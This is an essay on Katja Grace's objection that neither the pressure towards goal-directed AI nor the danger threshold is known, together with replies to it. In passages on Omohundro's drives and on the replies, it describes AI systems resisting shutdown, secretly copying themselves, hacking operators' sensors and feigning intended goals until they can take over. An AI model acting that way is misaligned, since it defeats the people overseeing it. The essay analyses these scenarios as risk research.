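# Katja Grace's objection that neither the pressure towards goal-directed AI nor the danger threshold is known

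## Why AI systems were expected to become goal-directed

The case for existential risk from artificial intelligence is an argument that AI systems far more capable than people could take control of the future away from them, perhaps by wiping them out. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, condensed that case into three steps and then listed the gaps she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk; Grace writes for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.) One of the gaps was that nobody knew how strong the pressures towards goal-pursuing AI are, or how much goal pursuit a catastrophe would take. The steps run roughly as follows:

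1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes such systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they will be able to take it over.

The reasons Grace gives for the second step are that a safe goal is hard to find and hard to get into a machine. Nobody has a usable way of specifying human goals, and goals that merely resemble them may still conflict with them badly. Maximising a company's revenue, for example, might serve the company well until the system had enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. For the third step, she describes a fast route, through rapid self-improvement or some very destructive invention, and a slow one, in which the more intelligent party gradually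 gains the power and resources.

Her objection about unknown quantities challenges only the first step, on which the other two depend. Those two describe what goal-directed systems would aim at and whether they would prevail, so a person can accept both and still expect little danger if few such systems ever exist.

"Goal-directed" has no agreed definition. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, used it for a system that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. By this definition, systems can be more or less goal-directed. A taxi driver who tries one side street after another when the road is blocked is more goal-directed about getting a passenger to the station than a tram that stops when its track is blocked.

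A utility maximiser is the extreme case. It assigns a fixed value to each outcome (its utility function) and always takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a delivery system values only the number of parcels delivered. One route delivers 10 parcels for certain, and another has an even chance of delivering 24 or none. The risky route has an expected value of 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 0 = 12, so the maximiser takes it. By the same rule, it takes any other action that would increase the expected number of deliveries, even one its designers never thought of.

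Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Grace illustrates this with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But each project might fail for lack of energy, so the two could end up competing for it.

### Why a harmless goal is no protection

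Steve Omohundro (2007) made the best-known early argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, make their goals explicit, guard those goals against change, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

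In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short presentation from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot with a seemingly harmless goal, playing chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, plays better with more hardware, and may not play at all if its goal changes. A powerful enough robot would therefore resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and take what resources it could, even though nobody had designed it to do so.

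*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) later reduced each drive to a single conditional beginning "If your goal is to play good chess". The condition matters because a program that only takes in a board position and puts out a move could beat every human player without having any reason to protect its power supply. Omohundro's argument covers all intelligent systems because the talk defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by the actions most likely to accomplish it. Anyone who uses "intelligent" more loosely still has to show that capable systems will fit this definition, which is the purpose of the first step.

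Even some systems with goals are exceptions. Omohundro mentions the perverse case of a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Grace gives the more ordinary example of a chess player who cares mostly about winning the current timed game, and so should not use up time in that game gathering resources to play better chess. The drives are weak unless the goal extends some way into the future.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) pairs the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Together, the theses make it hard to trust that a very intelligent machine would have sensible goals, but they give no reason to expect it to have goals at all.

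### Three forces

Grace's summary contains three such reasons. She calls them forces, meaning pressures that make AI systems more goal-directed than they would otherwise be.

The most familiar reason to expect goal-directed AI is economic demand. Suppose a firm wants to cut its delivery costs. A system that only answers questions could do nearly all of the thinking, but an employee would have to work out from the objective what to ask at each step. A goal-directed system would take the objective and do that part as well. In Grace's account, its appeal to buyers is entirely that it automates the high-level strategising along with the rest. Even people who doubt that intelligence requires goals tend to agree that there is such demand. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, holds that a superintelligent system could choose its actions without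 a goal, simply because someone had programmed it that way, but that economic efficiency makes goal-directed systems quite likely by default.

Training could also produce goal-directed systems without anyone intending to build them. In machine learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to raise its score on a task, and the designers do not choose the method the network ends up using. For example, a network that learns to get through mazes might store the correct turn for every corner it has met, or it might represent where the exit is and search for a way there. On a few fixed mazes, the two methods score equally well. If the mazes keep changing, only the searching method keeps scoring well, so training will tend to select it, even though the designers asked only for a high score. In the worst case, which Grace takes up under the second step, the resulting system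 has a goal of its own, understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act.

It was an open question in 2022 how often training would produce goal-directed AI systems. Grace wrote that she did not know what kind of entity the training methods of the time most naturally produced. She guessed that it was closer to a large bundle of reflexes, "at least at present", but added that present systems were not the concern.

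The pressure towards goal-directedness that theorists have studied most is coherence, the consistency of a system's choices with one another. A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences ends up worse off by its own standards, and so has reason to become consistent. In the standard example, the money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash.

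- A trader offers C in exchange for A. The agent prefers C, pays 1 and has 9 left.
- The trader offers B for C. The agent prefers B, pays 1 and has 8 left.
- The trader offers A for B. The agent prefers A, pays 1 and has 7 left.

It now holds A again and is 3 poorer. It approved of every swap, and the trader can start again. No utility function describes these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), and the first two inequalities imply u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third.

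The loss can occur without a swindler. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy. *There are no coherence theorems*, a later attack on this whole family of arguments, identifies the general notion behind all the variants as the dominated strategy, which is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states the usual conclusion, that an agent which avoids all such predictable losses must be maximising expected utility.

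Coherence arguments can show that an agent is losing money, but as Grace wrote in 2021, they will not "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". She saw three ways they could matter. The agent might reform its own preferences, its makers might select or design for consistency, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. AI Impacts lists four conditions for self-reform. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in the relations among a great many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must lead the agent to fix its preferences, rather than to conclude that losing money is fine because each exchange was good. Finally, the agent must be able to change its preferences.

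Omohundro expected advanced AI to meet these conditions easily. He argued that rivals in a market or in evolution punish only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving system would look for every possible weakness and remove it if doing so did not take too many resources. He gave no figure for how many resources would be too many, or for how large the chance of loss must be.

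### What coherence arguments show about behaviour

By 2018, it was common to argue that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous because it would be coherent. On this argument, people should not expect to find an exploitable inconsistency in the agent's behaviour, since the agent could have found it too. The agent would therefore look to them like an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous. In the 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah accepted that the agent would look like an expected utility maximiser but denied that this implies danger.

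His proof starts with an agent's entire policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history *h* of the world. He then defines a utility function U(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if *a* is the action the policy takes after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the agent maximises U. The same construction works for every policy. Grace illustrates this with a creature that lies on the ground twitching and so maximises the utility function on which exactly those twitches are best.

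An agent that paid 3 to get back to A may have wanted that exact sequence of swaps. If so, it lost nothing by its own standards and was not money-pumped. Grace compares it to a traveller who buys a ticket to Paris and then another ticket home. The traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris, so the airline has not money-pumped them.

Shah anticipated the objection that this would make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result behind expected utility, vacuous. He answered that most of the theorem's axioms concern choices between lotteries. An observer who knows exactly what an agent will do in a deterministic world sees only one history chosen over others, with no lotteries involved, and can always fit that choice into a consistent ranking. In the post, Shah disputed the inference from intelligence to goal-directedness, but not the separate claim that humans are particularly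 likely to build goal-directed agents.

Shah's argument is logically hard to fault. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response on the same forum, calls it technically sound and objects only that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace's 2021 post tried to supply such a connection. She first argued that Shah had addressed what is logically possible, when the question is what is probable. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour entirely, it may make some behaviours much more common than others.

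Her second point was that an agent's outward behaviour does not settle whether it is coherent. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer can always explain this by supposing some preference, such as a fondness for talking to the gym's sales program. But if the program's internal mechanism favours a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then the program is wasting money it values, and it or its maker has a reason to correct the inconsistency.

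Grace still needed to show that such repairs lead towards goals, since a repaired system might in theory do nothing but twitch. She offered hypotheses but did not test them. A system that trades red balls for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It therefore keeps roughly the preferences it had, but stops wasting effort on conflicts that kept it from making progress. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans, for example, spends much of its effort undoing earlier work. On average, then, more coherent systems push harder in some direction. That seems plausible for systems that already have something like preferences, but Grace conceded that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a system without any.

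Grace also conceded that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and have not managed it. For example, they still exhibit the Allais paradox, in which people's usual choices between gambles fit no single utility function. She would not put too much weight on this, because computers have quickly done things that took evolution ages. According to the AI Impacts page, the pressure towards coherence may operate, "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Even the direction of the pressure is somewhat uncertain. In Grace's 2022 example, an entity prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is erratic about oranges and pears and sets the two equal, but its preferences are still circular. Grace had already defended the existence of this pressure in an earlier post, and her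 new objection was about its strength.

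## Grace's objection of 2022: two unknown quantities

The objection takes up four sentences of Grace's list, which she published on 31 August 2022 and reposted on the forum LessWrong on 14 October. She presumes that the forces towards goal-directedness have finite strength. If coherence arguments describe a real pressure on machines to become more like utility maximisers, a given machine will change at some particular rate, and the only way to learn that rate is to investigate. Likewise, some particular amount of goal-directedness would be enough for disaster. Grace supposes that a utility maximiser would cause disaster and a rock would not, so the threshold lies somewhere between them. Someone who knows that a force exists, and even its direction, therefore still does not know whether it will cause disaster within a given time.

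How soon AI systems become dangerous depends heavily on the two unknown quantities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose goal-directedness runs from 0 for a rock to 100 for a utility maximiser, and AI systems start at 20. If the pressure adds *r* points a year and the danger threshold is *B*, they reach it after (*B* − 20)/*r* years. That is 2 years if *r* is 10 and *B* is 40, but 60 years if *r* is 1 and *B* is 80.

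A force can also weaken over time. Suppose each year the systems cover half the remaining distance to 60, perhaps because buyers have no use for anything beyond that. They go from 20 to 40, then to 50, then to 55, and never reach 80.

| Yearly rise (invented) | Time to reach a bar of 40 | Time to reach a bar of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 years | 6 years |
| 1 point | 20 years | 60 years |
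| Half the remaining distance to 60 | 1 year | Never |

The force that runs out reaches a bar of 40 before the other two, so even an accurate measurement of the first year's rise would not show what happens at 80. All three forces push in the same direction, so an argument for the direction alone does not rule out any entry in the table.

The length of time matters because people can use it. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a June 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace argued that if something might kill you, it is good to have longer to find a way out. Researchers are working on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals people intend), and slower change gives everyone more chance to notice problems. She was arguing for slowing AI down, but the same reasoning shows why it matters whether a force needs 60 years or 2.

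Other forces may also push away from goal-directed AI. In her 2021 post on coherence, Grace had already written that an incentive for something, all else equal, does not mean it will happen. The pressure on a creature to become coherent depends on the downsides of changing. Humans may even have been under pressure to seem incoherent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that systems with long-run goals would do best in the long run and so eventually proliferate. Grace agreed that this selection effect exists, but thought it was unclear how strong it was relative to everything else. She said that animals with long-term goals may be more likely to survive, but people also select animals for being delicious, and cows don't have very long-term goals. She thought it was easy to notice one effect and forget to ask what else will affect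 the outcome.

Grace makes the same kind of objection to later steps in the case for existential risk. AI that helps to improve AI creates a feedback loop, but technology already helps to improve technology, and such loops can run at very different speeds. Similarly, controlling the universe would help with most goals if it took no effort, but for almost any human goal it would take far too much effort to consider. It would probably take an advanced AI system less effort, and she wants to know how much less.

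### Between a rock and a utility maximiser

No physical system can reach the top of the scale, because always finding the action with the highest expected value would take more computation than any machine could perform. Grace therefore counts every real system that pushes towards a goal, including humans, as a pseudo-agent.

Grace imagines a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. The next system might be a thermostat with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, followed by one that intelligently controls the windows as well. A system much further along takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which might include upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a vast mining empire. Grace writes that humans might not be very far along this spectrum, but that they already seem enough like utility maximisers to be alarming.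 This is the closest she comes to saying how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous.

Corporations are harder to place relative to the danger threshold. At the end of her list, Grace reruns the whole argument for existential risk with corporations in place of AI systems. They clearly pursue goals, they can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and their goals differ from humanity's. Yet people do not generally consider them a threat to human survival. One could answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, that they are not smart enough, or that they are not coherent enough. The last answer places corporations below the threshold, so anyone who gives it has to explain why AI systems would be above it. But either of the other answers would also explain why corporations have not destroyed the world, so the comparison alone can't show where the threshold is.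 Grace also suggested on Hear This Idea that corporations might be destroying the world very slowly.

Grace also doubts that one scale is enough to measure goal-directedness. A system's tendency to modify itself to become more coherent may have little to do with how consistently it evaluates its options. Suppose one system evaluates its options consistently and never alters itself, while another evaluates them inconsistently and keeps trying to fix this. An overall score might rate both the same, although the second could be much more dangerous in ten years. If goal-directedness has several dimensions like this, no single number can mark the danger threshold, and a pressure towards goal-directedness may increase one trait without affecting another.

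This doubt comes from the objection just before it in her list, which is that "goal-directedness" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. Buyers might want systems that reliably get a job done, but the argument for disaster requires a zealous drive to control everything. If these are different properties, demand for reliable systems could grow indefinitely without bringing disaster closer. The objection about unknown quantities would still apply even if everyone agreed on a single meaning. A critic could accept that the forces increase the property that makes AI dangerous, and still need to know how fast they increase it and how much is too much.

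### Systems that stop short

Grace's idea of a weak pseudo-agent is relevant to both objections. Such a system strongly increases the chance of some outcome but is less like a utility maximiser than a human is. For example, it might not search for new ways to bring the outcome about, or modify itself to pursue it more consistently.

Grace's example is a machine built from a huge number of IF-THEN rules. One rule might be "if body is in hallway, move North", and another might raise the machine's hands to its waist when it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. For every state the machine can be in, the rules give a direction for each of its parts to move. She expects that someone could build such a machine to tidy a house reliably. But since nothing inside it works out how to tidy the house, there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ways to do so, or to work well in a house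 unlike the one its designers had in mind.

Grace sees "zero pressure" for this house-tidying machine to become more coherent, unless some of its rules happen to lead it to think about changing itself. Its owner might still exert pressure. In a footnote to her 2021 post, Grace imagines a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better, so the owner has a reason to correct the AI. The house tidier's owner could correct it too, but might do so by adding another rule, which would not make the machine any more inclined to improve itself.

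Owners also have reason not to want too much goal-directedness. Grace takes a premise from the argument for risk, that a utility maximiser is hard to use without great destruction. If so, less extreme systems will probably cause smaller departures from what their users expected. Suppose a delivery firm can choose among increasingly goal-directed systems. Each step up saves more money but makes the system more likely to do something unwelcome, such as cancelling the insurance on the vans. The firm will stop when the added trouble from the next step would outweigh the added savings.

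Grace therefore expects the market to favour a level of pseudo-agency that achieves a lot of what users want without too many side effects. She thinks this level is probably higher than would be best for society, because some side effects harm other people. The delivery firm, for example, has little reason to care if its vans clog residential streets. But she sees no reason to think the favoured level would be very high.

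Her evidence for this is anecdotal, and she calls it minor. She writes that employers would often prefer someone who predictably follows rules to someone who tries to advance the company in unforeseen ways. On Hear This Idea she added the example of a system that makes appointments by looking at a calendar, working out what else is going on and calling the person concerned. This looks goal-directed to a buyer, but it isn't clear that the system is maximising anything.

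One of the hosts compared an AI told to maximise the number of paperclips with one told to act like a really smart chief executive of a paperclip company. Grace thought this was a good example, but could see how the imitation chief executive might still go badly wrong, because real chief executives think about how to maximise things and people sometimes try to make their own thinking more goal-directed. But she said that humans do not seem to be getting much more goal-directed very rapidly.

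The economic disincentive is limited by how well buyers can foresee the harm, so it would do little to prevent the sale of a system that behaved well until it was free to do otherwise. It also applies mainly to what people set out to build. Grace thinks the arguments from training and coherence are more likely than the economic one to point towards something close to utility maximisation, although she isn't sure of that either.

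### A repair that leaves the circle intact

Pressure towards coherence would seem the likeliest force to take a system all the way to utility maximisation. But the pressure works through repairs that an incoherent system makes to itself, and Grace's fruit example shows how a repair can fail. The entity's preferences are

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples.

Suppose that, as in the money pump, it pays 1 to exchange a fruit for one it prefers, and that it exchanges equally valued fruits for nothing. A trip from apple to pear to orange to banana and back to apple then costs it 3. Setting oranges equal to pears, the pair it is erratic about, changes its preferences to

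apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples.

The agent no longer pays to exchange a pear for an orange, but it still pays for the other two exchanges, so it loses 2 each time it goes round the circle. Grace describes the new preferences as exactly as incoherent as the old ones, which is true in the sense that no utility function fits either set. At these prices, though, the repair reduces the loss by a third.

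The entity could have fixed its preferences by reversing the one between pears and apples instead. Values of 3 for apples, 2 for bananas and oranges, and 1 for pears would then have fitted all of them. But it looked only at the pair of fruits it was being erratic about, and looking at one pair can't reveal that preferences form a circle. Grace guesses that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones in this situation, but she says that she doesn't know and that the example may not be a great model of how incoherent systems change.

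Søren Elverlin replied in a comment on the post that the worry is about the most capable AI, which nobody can rely on to fail such a simple task. If the entity wants the fruits only as a means to something else, it can look up their prices. Prices are numbers, so they can't form a circle in which each fruit is worth more than the next.

Elverlin's reply seems decisive against the fruit example as it stands, because a computer can search even a very long list of comparisons for circles. It is less convincing for things that a system values for their own sake, which have no market price, or for preferences that are not written down anywhere the system can read them, a difficulty AI Impacts had raised in 2021. The reply gives a reason to expect stronger pressure towards coherence, or at least more successful repairs, as systems become more capable, but it does not give a rate.

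### Signs of weak forces or a high bar

Grace follows each objection with a sketch of how the world might look if the gap turned out to matter. For this one she describes the following signs:

- The new AI economy contains few systems that do anything like utility maximisation.
- Most of the demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's text and image generators, which transform an input in some known way and do not try to bring about an outcome in the world.
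- Companies that set out to make AI systems that are not agents have no trouble doing so.
- Nobody ever observes an incoherent AI system making itself more coherent.
- Training never produces an agent unexpectedly.
- There are lots of vaguely agent-like systems, but they don't pose much of a problem.
- A few systems are at least as agent-like as humans, but they are a small part of the economy.

She adds that the world may have been heading for more goal-directed systems until ethical and safety concerns made people want them less, and that doing something else may not have been very hard.

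Most of these signs are evidence about the pressure towards goal-directed AI. Only the vaguely agent-like systems that cause little trouble are evidence about the danger threshold, and they would show only that it is higher than the level they had reached. All the signs could also hold for a decade even if the pressure were slow and continued for another fifty years. Grace said on Hear This Idea in 2023 that she thought the large language models of the time probably had no goals, and that those which acted like agents were in effect playing the role of one aloud.

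Grace offered the objection as a gap in the argument for AI risk, not as proof that advanced AI would be safe. She wrote that such a gap is "not necessarily unfillable" and that someone may already have filled it in work she had not read. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In the interview on Hear This Idea, she said that none of her counterarguments was decisive. Her last rough calculation, which covered the whole case and not just this objection, had given about a 19% chance of the world's destruction. She thought her estimate might have risen since then, but said this could just be visceral fear.

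## The replies from Jenner and Treutlein and from LessWrong

Five days after Grace reposted her list on LessWrong, the AI safety researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered it point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that earlier writers had already dealt with most of the gaps she identified, or that a slightly different version of the case for risk would not have them. They defended the claim that AI development without big advances in alignment will probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually. They set the timing aside, although Grace had asked whether a force would cause disaster within a particular time.

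Jenner and Treutlein use a different definition, calling a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever goes on inside it. Grace's house-tidying machine would count, although it is only a huge collection of IF-THEN rules. If a system merely suggests plans and people carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein treat the people and the system together as one goal-directed system, so the argument still applies to a firm that buys a machine that only gives advice. They leave out utility maximisation and coherence. They expect goal-directed systems to represent their goals explicitly, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

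This definition makes the first step of the case for risk easy to accept, because people want things done and will build systems that do them. But a thermostat also meets the definition, so goal-directedness alone is no longer a sign of danger. In their version, the danger comes from the difficulty of the system's objective.

### Difficult objectives

Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that a weak pseudo-agent, which doesn't look for new routes to its goal, could safely drive a car. But they think that a system that reliably prevented all diseases would have to find new routes, almost by definition, because humanity can't currently do this. They argue that most of these routes will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They think that safe routes should exist too, and that it should be possible to build a system that keeps to them, but that nobody knows how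 to do this for sufficiently difficult objectives. As evidence, they point out that training present-day systems to achieve objectives routinely has unintended side effects, which they expect to become more dangerous as the objectives demand more capability.

A task that humanity can't do doesn't necessarily require a new route. A system could do it by doing a familiar thing on a larger scale, such as checking every chest X-ray in the world on the day a hospital takes it. A new route may also stay within the task. If a program proves a theorem that no mathematician could prove, it has found a new route, but every step of the proof is mathematics. More computing power would have helped the program, so by Omohundro's argument it still has some reason to seek resources, but it may succeed without seeking them.

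It is also uncertain how many routes to a hard objective involve gaining resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Even these agents were biased towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires, which supports the general idea of instrumental convergence. But a bias can be small, and neither of these is a bias towards gaining resources, so they don't establish that most routes are dangerous.

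Jenner and Treutlein give two reasons why people will keep setting AI systems harder objectives. Some things that people want, such as an end to disease, are hard to achieve, and competition makes others hard. Grace had imagined an AI system that tries to win an election for the Democrats. Perhaps it could do so by placing advertisements extremely well, without being able to do anything worse. But if the other party has such a system too, winning becomes harder, and each side's improvements make it harder still for the other.

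Competition like this has no obvious end, but it doesn't always push the competitors to act outside the contest. Two chess programs can keep improving against each other for decades while producing only chess moves. In an election, extra advertising may eventually stop winning votes. The parties might then look for an advantage by more dangerous means, or stop paying for better systems. The example doesn't show which is more likely, or how quickly objectives would get harder.

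### Which comes first, danger or safety

Grace could therefore restate her question as how fast objectives are getting harder and how hard an objective must be before pursuing it is catastrophic. Jenner and Treutlein avoid having to answer this by recasting her objection as a question about how difficult it is to reach a permanently safe state. Their example of an objective that would lead there is preventing anyone else from building AI that destroys the world. If that is harder than the easiest catastrophic objective, people who keep building more capable systems will reach danger before safety.

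Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty runs from 0 to 100, pursuing an objective becomes catastrophic at 50, and a safe state requires a system that can manage 70. Whether capability rises by 10 points a year or by 1, it reaches 50 before 70. If a safe state requires only 40, people can reach it before capability gets to 50. The argument therefore depends only on which level is lower, not on their exact values or the speed of progress. This improves on an argument that depends on the strength of the pressure towards goal-directed AI and the level of goal-directedness at which AI becomes dangerous.

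Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that their evidence for the order is weak. Their impression is that every objective they know of that would lead to a permanently safe state is so hard that plans to achieve it would be catastrophic by default. They write that this impression rests on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than crisp quantitative arguments, and that disagreement about it could be an important crux.

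The order also settles the matter only if the danger level stays fixed. Suppose capability starts at 20 and rises by 5 points a year. It reaches a fixed danger level of 50 in 6 years. If alignment research raises that level by 4 points a year, capability takes 30 years to reach it, and if research raises it by 5 points a year, capability never does. So the speed, which Jenner and Treutlein set aside, matters again. They could correctly reply that their conclusion assumes no big advances in alignment, but a large part of Grace's question was how much time there is to make those advances.

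A commenter on their post similarly called the capability needed for a takeover a moving target, because people will get better at controlling AI as they gain experience and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. The commenter compared this to how a modern soldier is far more powerful than one with a sword and shield, but still cannot take over the world alone because everyone else's weapons and institutions have changed too. One of the two authors replied that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. The author agreed that help from other AI systems was an important possibility, but thought that nobody currently knew how to make the proposed methods work well enough.

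Another commenter questioned whether people need a permanently safe state, since the risk could fall so quickly that the total chance of catastrophe over all future time stays well below certainty. For example, if the chance of catastrophe is 20% this year and halves every year, the total chance is about 35%. If it stays at 20% a year, the chance of surviving even ten years is about 11%. One of the authors agreed that this was a weakness of the post and had not yet found a better way to frame the argument.

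Jenner and Treutlein also answer Grace's comparison with corporations by appealing to corporations' limited capabilities. They think corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, since each consists of relatively few people, who agree only partly on what they want and have difficulty coordinating. On this view, a corporation could be as goal-directed as an AI system and still be much less dangerous, so the reply doesn't answer Grace's question about goal-directedness.

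### When trial and error fails

Grace argued that buyers would stop short of very goal-directed systems once side effects cost them more than the systems saved. Jenner and Treutlein restate this as the claim that if objectives above some level of difficulty lead to bad outcomes in practice, people won't go beyond that level until alignment has caught up. They agree that people mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly. But developers learn what will turn out badly largely by trial and error, and Jenner and Treutlein think it quite likely that this method will stop working too soon.

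It could stop working in two ways. People might not notice that outcomes are bad, and so drift slowly into a world with almost nothing of value. Or alignment techniques might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, with irreversible results. Jenner and Treutlein borrow an example of an AI that hacks all the sensors its operators rely on, so that everything appears fine. If people train an AI by rewarding whatever looks good to them, they will reward this as much as real success.

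A LessWrong commenter made the related objection that a utility maximiser which understood its situation would satisfy its users while it prepared to take over, so they would never see the lesser harms that are supposed to put buyers off.

This is a good reply when a system is already capable of such deception. But Grace's disincentive is supposed to affect buyers' choices before anyone has built such a system. The reply therefore depends on how long trial and error keeps working. Jenner and Treutlein ask whether it will work until people can hand alignment research to AI systems, or use AI in some other way that makes the future secure. They call this an important potential crux, but do not estimate when either point will come.

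### How low the bar might be

In a comment on Grace's post, Søren Elverlin argued that an AI will want to do something catastrophic if it is goal-directed enough to be influenced by Omohundro's drives, such as those towards self-protection and acquiring resources. He distinguished wanting to cause a catastrophe from having the means to do so.

Elverlin's criterion sets the threshold far below utility maximisation and gives researchers something to look for. But the drives can influence a system to any degree. One delivery system might ask its owner for a second server and accept a refusal, while another might secretly copy itself so that no one can turn it off. The drives influence both systems, but only the second is alarming. Elverlin does not specify how strong the influence must be, so part of Grace's question remains unanswered.

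Humans meet his criterion too, since they save money and try not to die, and most never attempt anything catastrophic. In a discussion of Grace's scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, one participant noted that humans have wiped out many species and have killed or oppressed other groups of people without being dangerous maximisers. This suggests that a human level of goal-directedness can be enough when one side is much more powerful than the other. If so, the danger threshold falls as a system's advantage over people grows, and a single figure for it would be misleading. Neither comment estimates how large the advantage would have to be.

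### Variation, search and self-modification

Alex Flint accepted that someone could build Grace's house-tidying machine without giving it any tendency to become more coherent. But he argued that if such machines vary at all, selection will surely favour the more strongly goal-directed ones. Suppose people copy the machines that tidy best, and the copies differ slightly. A machine that can deal with an unfamiliar kitchen may do better than one that can't, and its copies will spread. Flint regards overcoming this kind of selection as the alignment problem itself.

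His argument leaves out the size of the advantage. Suppose one machine in a thousand is more goal-directed than the rest, and the ratio of these machines to ordinary ones grows by 10% with each generation of copies. They make up half of all machines after a little over 70 generations, or after nearly 700 if the ratio grows by only 1% each time. The advantage could also be negative, since owners may prefer a machine that never rearranges the cupboards.

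Richard Korzekwa commented on the economic demand for goal-directed systems. Grace had written that they appeal to buyers because they automate high-level strategising, and Korzekwa added that they can also find better strategies than the buyer would have, because they can search a wider range of actions. For example, if a delivery firm asks a system to lower delivery costs, rather than only to find the shortest route for each van, the system might propose lockers at railway stations so that many of the vans need not go out.

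This is a good reason to think Grace understated the demand for goal-directed systems. But the wider search that finds the lockers can also find the option of cancelling the insurance, so it makes the system both more useful and more likely to do something unwelcome. We can't tell from Korzekwa's argument which effect will be larger at a given level of goal-directedness.

In a separate LessWrong post about the cruxes in Grace's counterarguments, another reader defended the pressure towards coherence. The reader argued that the AI systems to worry about are those that become superintelligent by modifying themselves. These systems could make many modifications very quickly, so the reader thought it a mistake to ask whether each one makes the system more coherent. Either the system modifies itself in a random cycle, which would not be very smart, or it reaches a fixed point, where it sees no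 reason to change itself further. At that point it must look coherent to itself and, since it is smarter than people, to them too.

This is a stronger answer to the fruit example than pointing out that one repair may fail. After the first repair, the entity still loses 2 each time it goes round the circle, so it has a reason to try again. If it next sets pears equal to apples, it loses only 1. If it then sets bananas equal to apples, it loses nothing and has reached a coherent fixed point, but it now values all four fruits equally and has no reason to pursue any of them. A capable system would probably notice that this served its original desires poorly, but the fixed-point argument alone doesn't rule out this outcome.

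The argument also applies only to modifications that take little time and few resources, so a system may stop when the next repair would use more resources than it saved. The post's author also acknowledges that many pseudo-agents might instead build newer pseudo-agents within a large economy. Trust and reliability might then matter more than coherence, and might favour less goal-directed systems. The author thought this more likely if AI progress was slow. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on how fast AI systems will be able to improve themselves, which the argument doesn't establish.

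### Whether a few systems are enough

Several replies questioned whether the case for AI risk requires a typical AI system to be dangerous. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that narrow systems that do not optimise can exist "but won't matter". Konstantin Pilz argued that if more goal-directed agents are more capable, as Grace seemed to accept, they will dominate the future even if they are rare.

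Steven Byrnes agreed with Grace that advanced AI won't necessarily have a zealous drive to control the universe, but he didn't agree that it almost certainly won't. He wrote that the more groups build such AI, the more likely it is that one of them will build a system with that drive. To use an invented figure, if each project has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 5 projects and 87% with 100. The actual figure would depend on the same unknown pressures that Grace asked about.

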